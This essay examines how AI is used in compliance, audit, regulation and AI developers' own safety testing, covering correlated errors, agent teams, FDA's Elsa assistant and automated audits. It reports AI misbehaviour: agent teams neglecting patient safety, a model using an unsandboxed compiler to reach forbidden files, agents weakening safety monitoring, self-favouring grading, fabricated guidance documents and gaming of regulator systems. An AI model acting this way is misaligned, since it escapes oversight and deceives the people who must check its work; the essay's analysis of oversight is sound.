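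These comparisons measure success by what bank staff considered suspicious, so they can't count the laundering that both the old and the new system missed. A model can also inherit gaps from its training data. TD didn't monitor electronic transfers, so it had few reports about them. A model trained on TD's reports might have learned that such transfers were safe and still have beaten the old rules in a test on the bank's past cases.

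### What audit firms measured

Audit firms also depend on automated tools, for example to search a company's accounts for unusual entries. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, found that the six largest firms all had a process for certifying such tools before deployment, which included testing whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable results. Some firms had older tools that had never gone through the formal process, although the firms said they had tested them when they introduced them.

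None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used the most popular tools, typically to manage software licences. A firm might therefore know that 400 teams had used a tool, but not whether those teams missed fewer errors.

Most of the firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of it to notice when a change mattered. Recertifying after a change helps catch a faulty update, but not a problem caused by changed conditions, as at Starling, where the customer base grew and the screening interval stayed the same. One firm recertified every tool at least every three years, which would give it a chance to notice such a problem.

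The FRC collected this information in 2024, when the firms used generative AI only for supporting tasks, such as chatbots for staff. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, suggests that firms monitor tools for patterns of failure and recertify them when faults appear, when staff use them for something materially different, or after a certain time. Because it is hard to predict where these tools will perform badly, the guidance recommends testing them on unusual and varied cases. But it leaves the amount of testing and the acceptable number of errors to each firm's professional judgement.

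According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), published in July, some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation. The FRC's inspectors saw little of this in the audits they examined over the past year. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor these tools, which may show whether any firm has begun to measure how they affect audit quality.

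### When two checks miss the same cases

Adding a second check seems an obvious protection against a faulty first one. How much it helps depends on correlated error, which means that two checks fail on the same cases, so the second adds less than it seems to. If each check misses a share *m* of violations and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

$$\text{share that both miss} = m^2 + \rho \, m(1-m)$$

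If two checks each miss 10% of violations and their errors are independent, 1% of violations get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The table applies this formula to 1,000 violations.

| Correlation | Missed by the first check | Caught by the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
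| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A less accurate second check can therefore be better if it makes different mistakes. A person who misses 30% of violations, independently of the software, would leave 30 of the 1,000 undetected. A second model that misses only 10%, but whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first model's, would leave 55.

The FRC's guidance suggests having one language model review another's work, since different models may have different abilities and biases. It adds that even a single model can meaningfully review its own output if the prompt sets different priorities. This is plausible for slips such as internal contradictions, but there is evidence that models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer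 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

The 60% figure is a good reason not to assume that two models fail independently when a developer reports that a second model approved the first one's work. But it can't be used directly in the formula, which depends on how often both models fail on the same case, whether or not they give the same answer. The study also didn't test reviews of compliance files.

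Very different models will also fail together if they work from the same faulty input. At Starling, a second model checking customers against the same 39 names would have cleared the same people. A second check should therefore use separate evidence where possible, in this case a fresh copy of the Treasury's list.

The same arithmetic applies when many firms buy one vendor's software. Suppose a launderer moves money through five banks, and each bank has a 10% chance of missing the scheme. If the banks use independent systems, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they use the same model with the same settings, the chance could be as high as 10%. Launderers do try several banks. David, for example, used many and sent most of the money through TD, which had by far the most permissive procedures.

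Shared software also makes it harder for regulators to find gaps by comparing banks. If one bank reports half as many suspicious cases as similar banks, a regulator can ask why, but if they all miss the same cases, none stands out. But a vendor that learns of a gap can close it for every customer at once. UK financial firms already get many of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers, so it matters a great deal whether those suppliers hear about the missed cases their customers find.

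### Agents that leave the checking to each other

A second check adds nothing if nobody carries it out. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

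With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points below that of the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

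The researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it endangered patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem if they discovered it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because agents tended to keep to their own part of the work and leave the safety of the whole to others. The TD executive who assumed that colleagues were reading the same reports made a similar mistake.

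Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one agent became responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any part of it.

The study covers only Claude models and includes no compliance tasks. But a firm could easily divide an Annex IV file in the same way, with one agent collecting logs, another running tests and a third writing the text. Each might do its part well without asking whether the tests cover the right groups of applicants. The results suggest making one agent responsible for checking this, and a firm would be wise to make a named person responsible as well.

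### Rechecking files the software has cleared

A firm can look for gaps directly by taking a random sample of the files its software has cleared and having someone examine them again. If a share *r* of the cleared files contains a violation, the chance that a sample of *n* files includes at least one is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If 1% of cleared files contain a missed violation, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample at half an hour per file would take one person about four weeks. Finding no violations in it would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 missed violations among a million cleared files.

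Repeated samples can also reveal that conditions have changed. In the earlier example of a bank with a passive reviewer, new kinds of case raised the AI's misses from five violations per 1,000 files to 30, and the bank might not have noticed. A random recheck of 300 cleared files would turn up one or two violations before the change and about nine after it, a clear sign that the software was getting worse.

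The sample must come from everything the firm is supposed to monitor. At TD, a sample of transactions the software had cleared would have left out the 92% it never examined. Banks often test their thresholds by investigating transactions just below them, but this also misses transactions the software doesn't examine, and from 2018 to 2022 TD did it for only one of about 40 rules. A random sample can also miss a small category. If a new type of account makes up 0.1% of cleared files and all of those files contain violations, a random sample of 300 files has only a 26% chance of including one. The bank would do better to sample each type of account separately.

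When violations are very rare, it is better to test the software with known cases than to recheck a sample of customers. The fault in Starling's software lasted five and a half years, and rechecking 300 of its 3.5 million customers would almost certainly not have found a sanctioned person. But a tester could have picked one person at random from the Treasury's list and entered that person's details as a new customer. This would have taken a few minutes, and there was a 98.7% chance that the software would have failed to raise an alert, which would have exposed the fault.

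The calculation for random samples also assumes that the rechecker recognises every violation. If 1% of cleared files contain a violation and the rechecker notices only a fifth of them, the chance of finding any in 300 files falls from 95% to 45%, and it would take about 1,500 files to get back to 95%. A firm whose experienced staff have left may not have anyone who can do much better. It could use another model to recheck the files, but if that model misses the same kinds of violation as the first, it won't find them however large the sample is.

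## Regulators that use AI themselves

When a firm's staff and software miss the same violations, a regulator often has the next chance to find them, but its staff have limited time. If 40 reviewers each read 10 filings a month, they can read 400. If AI lets firms send 2,000, the reviewers can read a fifth of them or spend a fifth as long on each. A reviewer with 15 hours for a filing could repeat one of the firm's tests, but three hours might be just enough to read the filing.

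### Where the volume has grown

So far, the clearest increases are in complaints from the public. The table covers three European bodies that link the rise at least partly to AI. The Irish figures come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. The figures for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, come from *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). The figures for the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, come from Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) and Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026).

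| Body | Received in 2024 | Received in 2025 | What the office did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Data Protection Commission | 11,091 | 16,160 | Closed 12% more cases |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 | 2,725 | Found 23% more complaints admissible |
| European Ombudsman | 2,264 | 3,490 | 19% more inquiries |

The Irish commission took in 581 more cases than it closed in 2024, and 4,426 more in 2025. According to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026), only a quarter of the commission's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, and AI-written complaints take longer to handle because staff must first work out what the person is complaining about.

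Most of the complaints the European Data Protection Supervisor received were ones it has no power to handle. Going by the published percentages, these rose from about 450 to about 2,600. Turning away 2,600 complaints at 15 minutes each would take one person about four months. But the office also received more complaints it could act on, so the increase brought some useful information.

AI probably explains a good part of the rise in privacy complaints, since officials in several countries noticed its use independently, but nobody has measured how much. Irish officials recognise AI-written complaints when people paste in the chatbot's whole reply, sometimes with their own prompt, but they miss those from more careful users. In the Netherlands, complaints and tips rose by more than 75%, which the law firm Linklaters connects with growing public awareness of privacy rights. In Germany, where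 regulators also report chatbot-written complaints, staffing has barely changed and longer waits are likely, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*.

Filings from companies show no similar jump. The Irish commission received 16% fewer valid data breach notifications than in 2024. In the United States, suspicious activity reports rose 8% to 4.1 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). The Treasury's higher fiscal-year count grew by only about 2%, from 4.7 million (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings*, 2025) to 4.8 million (OlarteMoure, *Where Dirty Money Stops*, 2026). Nothing published so far seems to link this growth to AI.

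An increase in filings also matters less if nobody has to answer each one. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, produced nearly 400 analyses in fiscal 2024, or about one for every 12,000 reports. But it gives investigators direct access to the data (FinCEN, 2025), so a report that nobody read on arrival can become useful when someone searches for a name. In nearly 80% of IRS criminal investigations, the main subject appeared in such reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

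It is hard to judge how much AI has affected public comments on draft rules. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, writes that AI-generated comments are already flooding American agencies, but gives no count and cites a commentary from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The volume of comments was a burden even without AI. Caputo's example is the revision of a limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

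A flood of filings from firms is still a forecast, but complaints from the public already take up hours that regulators could have spent inspecting firms. Regulators can limit the volume without AI because they decide what a filing looks like. The essay *Can we rely on law* argues that AI will favour regulated companies if legal procedures hardly change, but will favour regulators if they use their power over those procedures. For example, a regulator could limit complaints to 300 words and ask for further details only if it opens a case.

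### Elsa, the American drug regulator's assistant

The US government's 2025 list of its own AI systems has 3,611 entries, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Caputo. One of the best documented is Elsa, a language-model assistant that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched in June 2025. Its first uses included summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing clinical trial plans and picking out sites to inspect (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*).

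Staff soon found errors. In NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, from July 2025, an FDA reviewer said that Elsa had made up guidance documents so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for them. The reviewer sensibly stopped using it to draft letters that cited guidance, since a company might have redesigned a trial to meet a requirement that didn't exist. The health department replied that all language models hallucinate, that it had added safeguards and training, and that Elsa had made staff more efficient. The reviewer's account shows that Elsa made errors but not how often.

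The same reviewer said Elsa couldn't read the agency's files because the FDA didn't want engineers at its supplier, Anthropic, to see them. The FDA had announced Elsa as a secure way for staff to access internal documents. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, came with HALO, a platform that joins more than 40 separate data systems, so reviewers can now search them through Elsa. This gives reviewers more information, but Athni warns that a retrieval error can spread through a whole review instead of staying within one query.

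Officials describe the results mainly in terms of use and speed. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), the health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers use AI tools, and an FDA official said that AI lets the agency handle freedom of information requests about 85% more efficiently. That could mean that staff handle 85% more requests per hour, which would cut the time per request by 46%, or that each request takes 85% less time, which would let them handle almost seven times as many. Neither figure includes an error rate, and the number of users is a poor measure of quality here, as it was at the British audit firms.

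The FDA says that people check Elsa's work at every stage and that AI makes no regulatory decisions, though the agency doesn't rule out letting it do so in the future. But some of AI's supporting tasks affect what the agency learns. For instance, AI helps identify low-risk sites for a trial of one-day inspections. If it wrongly classes a dangerous factory as low-risk, the inspector has less time there to discover the mistake. The FDA could measure how often this happens by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites that AI picked for short inspections.

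Regulators also need staff to check AI output. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A reviewer who takes over a departed colleague's files has more reason to rely on Elsa's summary and less time to compare it with the study.

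Financial supervisors have used narrower tools for years. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, uses Heimdall, which reads questionnaires completed by candidates for bank boards and flags answers for a supervisor to examine. A wrong flag takes a few minutes to check, but a missed one could put an unsuitable person on a bank's board, so supervisors need to know how often the tool misses an answer it should have flagged, as well as how much time it saves.

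### Firms' systems and regulators' systems in direct contact

O'Keefe and Frazier think automated compliance would work even better if regulators automated their side too. A firm's system could work out how a draft rule would affect the firm and send comments for the regulator's system to analyse. Because drafting would take little effort, officials could try many versions of a rule before choosing one. They would still need to check the sources. NOTUS noted that a report published by a federal health commission in May 2025 cited non-existent studies, possibly because of an AI tool.

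A firm's system could also query the regulator's system for guidance and get an answer almost at once. The applicant-ranking firm might ask whether a planned redesign would take its product out of the high-risk category. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that the regulator's system could withhold the firm's disclosures from human officials unless they become relevant to a later dispute. Firms would then have less reason to fear that their questions could be used against them. Small firms would probably gain most, because many can't afford a lawyer and now have to guess.

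If no official reads these exchanges, though, the regulator loses a source of information. Sixty firms might ask in the same month whether adding a person who approves each output would take their product outside the AI Act. A lawyer who read the questions would learn about a possible loophole before most of the firms had used it, and might also notice that the system was giving all 60 the wrong answer. Without a reader, the mistake could last until one of the firms ended up in court, and the other 59 could fairly say they had followed official advice.

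Secrecy would also make it easier to game the system. A firm's agent could submit 200 descriptions of one product and keep the one that passed, and nobody would see the 199 that failed. The regulator could limit repeat submissions, but it would have to recognise when differently worded descriptions refer to the same product.

Limited confidentiality seems better than complete secrecy. One office could read a sample of the exchanges with the firms' names removed, and the law could bar it from passing them to enforcement staff. Firms would lose a little confidentiality, and the regulator would learn what they were asking. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that many tasks of government should stay exclusively human, and they cite work by Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, on the risks of automating the central ones.

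### What an agency may hand to AI

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems with expert agencies. Congress creates agencies because it lacks the time and knowledge to decide questions such as which drugs are safe. An agency then knows more than the legislators and judges who oversee it, and it may drift from the purpose Congress gave it. Caputo takes several lessons from administrative law, which has dealt with this problem for more than a century.

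- Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance.
- People should make some decisions themselves or keep close control of them. Caputo's examples are critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.
- Overseers who can't judge a decision can still require reasons and a fixed procedure.
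- The people whom a decision affects should have a chance to comment, and the AI should have to address what they say.
- Relying on someone else's expertise is often reasonable, as Congress does whenever it creates an agency.

When an AI company must set the threshold for giving a model a full safety evaluation, Caputo thinks an AI system could research and propose that threshold under clear instructions, and an accountable person could accept or reject it. The Irish data protection office could similarly use software to group complaints by company and type of violation, and have a person decide which companies to investigate.

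The comparison between officials and language models is weakest when it comes to giving reasons. A court can order an official to explain a decision under oath, and an official who lies risks losing the job. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its output, as Caputo acknowledges in the later article. The person who accepts or rejects a proposed threshold may also approve whatever the system suggests, for the same reasons reviewers elsewhere approve wrong answers. Caputo presents the 2025 paper as a preliminary sketch, and it doesn't yet give agencies a rule for sorting tasks.

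### Courts that defer only after an audit

American judges often lack the expertise to decide whether an agency is right, so they check whether it followed the proper procedure and gave reasons. But an agency that uses AI can have a good explanation written after the decision. In a 2026 article, Caputo therefore proposes "deference to audit", in which judges look at how the agency tested its system.

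1. The agency compiles a "Model and System Dossier". This describes what the system does, the data it uses, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, every change to it, and the officials responsible. It also records whether staff review the output and whether they ever overrule it.
2. Independent auditors verify that the agency has met set standards.
3. If someone challenges a decision, the court checks that the agency complied with the audit rules. If it did, the court presumes that the technical side of the decision was reasonable.
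4. The challenger can still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed. A general claim that AI is untrustworthy isn't enough.
5. If an update substantially changes the results, the reasoning or the effect on particular groups, the agency must revise the dossier, give notice and explain what it expects to happen.

One audit can cover many decisions. An audit that takes 2,000 hours works out to 72 seconds for each of 100,000 decisions on disability benefits, far less than rechecking each one would take. Caputo therefore expects the work of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But the saving shrinks if the system keeps changing. The FDA went from the first version of Elsa to the fourth in eleven months and switched to another company's model in that time, which might have required several new audits.

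The government's compliance could also be merely symbolic. Judges who defer to audits could accept a well-organised dossier as uncritically as the judges in Edelman's research accepted employers' equal-opportunity offices. Caputo concedes that courts can confirm that an agency produced the documents but not that they are accurate. The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on the auditors.

### Who would do the audits

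Caputo proposes combining three kinds of auditor. Agencies would have their own audit units, though these may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they examine. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, would provide outside checks. A central body, perhaps in the White House budget office, would review the systems that affect people most.

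The budget office has the weakest claim to independence. In April 2025 it told agencies to adopt AI faster, so it would be auditing the results of its own instruction. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protection that kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies, so an official who finds fault with a system the president favours now has less job security. GAO answers to Congress, so it is better placed to publish an unwelcome result, but Caputo says it and the other outside bodies would need more technical capacity.

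If three people need two months to audit one system, auditing the 445 high-impact systems would take roughly 220 people a full year. They would have to re-audit any system that had changed substantially in the meantime. AI could do part of this work, but an auditor's model may well miss the same errors as the agency's, so the human auditors would need their own tests.

The same shortage affects O'Keefe and Frazier's direct exchange. Somebody would have to test whether the regulator's system gives correct guidance and whether firms have learned to manipulate it. A regulator that automated its guidance because it had too few lawyers would need some of those lawyers to check the answers. Automation could still save its lawyers time overall, since a few of them could check a sample of the guidance given to thousands of firms.

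### Obstacles that better AI won't remove

Pay is one reason regulators lack such people. In 2025 the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, was trying to raise $4 million to place 15 to 20 engineers, data scientists and product leaders at the FDA, according to NOTUS. That comes to between $200,000 and $267,000 each. Pay for most federal employees on the general scale was capped at $195,200 that year, although the FDA can pay some specialists more. The engineers would have remained the non-profit's employees, which prompted Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, to compare them to a Trojan horse. The FDA said it had no arrangement with the institute.

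Security rules slowed the work with Anthropic as well. Its engineers, who understood the model, lacked the clearances they needed to sit with the FDA staff who understood the reviews. Then, on 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The order arose from a dispute about limits on military use that was unrelated to drug reviews.

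The health department soon cut off its employees' access to Anthropic's Claude and told FDA staff that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model. One FDA employee told NOTUS (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*) that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", because reviewers had spent a year learning to work with Claude. A court paused the order on 26 March, according to the federal government's purchasing agency (GSA, 2026). But by late May, Athni described the move to Gemini as complete.

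Regulators can reduce this dependence on one supplier through their contracts. Caputo recommends a right to audit the system and a right to move the agency's work elsewhere, and suggests that governments build their own systems for the most important tasks. These measures need steady management, which the FDA lacked for part of 2026. By July, the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and the commissioner who had promoted Elsa had all left, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*. RAPS reports in *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* that the agency has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

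Regulated companies can also influence the regulator. Fees from drug and device makers pay for part of the FDA's work. Califf, who supports using AI at the agency, warned that partnerships with technology companies could create further conflicts of interest. A regulator of AI developers would find these conflicts harder to avoid, because it would supervise the companies that make the best tools.

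Even an independent regulator with excellent software can analyse only the data it has. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. Without these reports, officials may know little about a dangerous model. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, which it treats as separate from the models behind them. If a developer decides that an event inside its own laboratory doesn't count and doesn't report it, the regulator's software will have no report to analyse.

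## Oversight of AI developers when they automate their own safety evidence

Outsiders who oversee an AI developer rely mainly on four kinds of evidence. Capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into misbehaving. Risk reports present arguments, based on these results, about how dangerous the model is, and incident reports describe what has gone wrong. The developer produces most of this evidence itself, often with help from its own models.

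### How much of the evidence comes from AI

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and shows how the company divides the work between people and machines. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

| Evidence | Automated part | Human or outside part |
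|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Some biology tests; Claude plays the targets of a simulated influence campaign | Other biology and chemistry tests; outside tests by the evaluator METR |
| Red-teaming | AI attackers; models that help review transcripts | Attacks from public competitions; experts who read hundreds of transcripts |
| Risk reports and system cards | Claude reviews a draft of the alignment section | Staff judge the level of risk |
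| Incident reports | Software scans the company's own use of the model | Outside testers caught recent incidents that internal tests missed |

Anthropic's "automated behavioural audit" leaves little of the routine work to people. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, hugobowne's summary of the method Anthropic used for an earlier model, describes an audit that started from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An "investigator" model played the user in 2,300 sessions and invented the results of the tested model's actions. A separate "judge" model then scored the tested model on about 30 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty.

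For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of them. Suppose the experts read 500 of 50,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious failure. They would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of the 50 failures. Anthropic chose transcripts in several ways, and models helped with the review, which improves the odds of finding any failure that the models recognise.

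Some tests lose their meaning when AI plays the human participants. In the influence campaign test, a version of the model without the usual safety training scored close to the maximum, but the people it tried to influence were simulated by Claude. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because simulated users can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

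OpenAI also combines human and automated testing. It tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from its human red-teaming, and used automated testing to help assess the model's hacking ability. Human red-teaming is still standard practice in AI safety, according to O'Keefe and Frazier.

### Claude as a reviewer of Anthropic

Before publishing the system card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal Slack channels and asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment section misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and "unusually candid" but also listed omissions. For instance, the draft mentioned two worrying observations only in aggregate, and its list of the audit's blind spots was missing some that staff had identified.

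Anthropic published the review with a reply. Anthropic said it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations from outside partners, and that it considered them less concerning than an incident it did report. Readers therefore learned of two cases they would otherwise have missed, but not what happened in them.

The review gave outsiders some information from internal messages that they could not have read themselves. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote the question, decided which channels the reviewer could search, and asked for a summary suitable for publication. A regulator with the power to do so could put its own questions to a model with the same access and receive the full answers.

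A model may also favour its own developer's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The effect may be small, since *Section 4b*, by hugobowne, reports that it was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in two earlier Claude models. If scores were spread evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.2 points would move about 2% of transcripts across a pass mark. Anthropic could avoid some of this bias by not telling the grading model who wrote the transcript.

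Shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem, because hiding the author's name does not remove them. In one case, an outside partner let Fable 5.1 send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the closed environment where it worked. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model hid nothing and changed nothing outside the test.

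Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this case and other recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and that its internal evaluations did not. The cybersecurity incidents made Anthropic less certain about alignment risk, and it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" instead of "very low". A company that had relied only on its own models might have kept the "very low" rating.

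AI systems can also interfere with the software that checks them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### Meta's product reviews

Meta has automated a broader kind of review, its pre-launch product reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, cites internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments, which look for harm to users' privacy, danger to minors and the spread of false or violent content. Meta also develops AI models, and it was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

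Until then, people had done nearly all the reviews, and a new feature could not reach billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, the team building the feature fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person still reviews some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to request a human review.

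Meta has a legal reason to take these reviews seriously. It agreed to privacy oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that agreement. The 2019 settlement also requires independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching products faster and with less opposition would cause more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought a company needs to use more AI if it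 is to be both fast and careful, but that people must check the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write rules in advance, for example on deleting data, and software applies them. Anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. He also confirmed that product teams would fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision.

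These accounts are compatible, because people may write every rule while software selects which rules apply, based on information from the product team. If a team doesn't mention that many of its users are teenagers, the software may leave out the rules that protect them, whereas a human assessor might have asked about users' ages. The old process gave the decision to someone with less interest in an early launch, so the new one reduces independence even if the software never makes a mistake.

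In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Michel Protti, its chief compliance officer for products, said in a memo that routine work no longer needed as many people (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance doubted that AI was the main cause, because the published parts of the memo mentioned automation rather than AI and because Meta had hired heavily in earlier years.

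By March 2026 the new process was in general use. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI does the first pass in most of the company's tens of thousands of reviews a year, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious problems. The stated goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default". Protti said the program finds risks earlier and applies standards more consistently, which is plausible because the software can examine code while engineers are still writing it.

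But Protti gave no error rates. Suppose Meta does 30,000 reviews a year, automates 90% of them and misses a serious risk in 0.5% of the automated ones. It would then let through 135 risky products or updates a year. Meta should be able to estimate the real figure from its audits of automated decisions, and the independent auditors could ask for it.

Later legal news about Meta doesn't show how well the reviews work. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Some of the statements in that case date from the aftermath of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, long before the automated reviews began. In November a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the $5 billion settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed.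 Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). If the judge agrees, the FTC may have less power to act on problems with the reviews.

### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

Research on making models safer provides stronger evidence in favour of automation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

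1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five "researcher" agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and one another's results. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
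5. The agents shared the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test therefore scores 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. If a method scores 0.5 on two tests and zero on the third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean kept agents from neglecting one test to do well on another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

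On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because each researcher had up to eight hours to write one proposal and couldn't test or revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

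Even so, trial and error by agents is cheap. Agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training, while a researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a developer's real work, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that same audit. The result shows that an AI can improve a stronger model's score, but not how much safer the model would be outside the audit.

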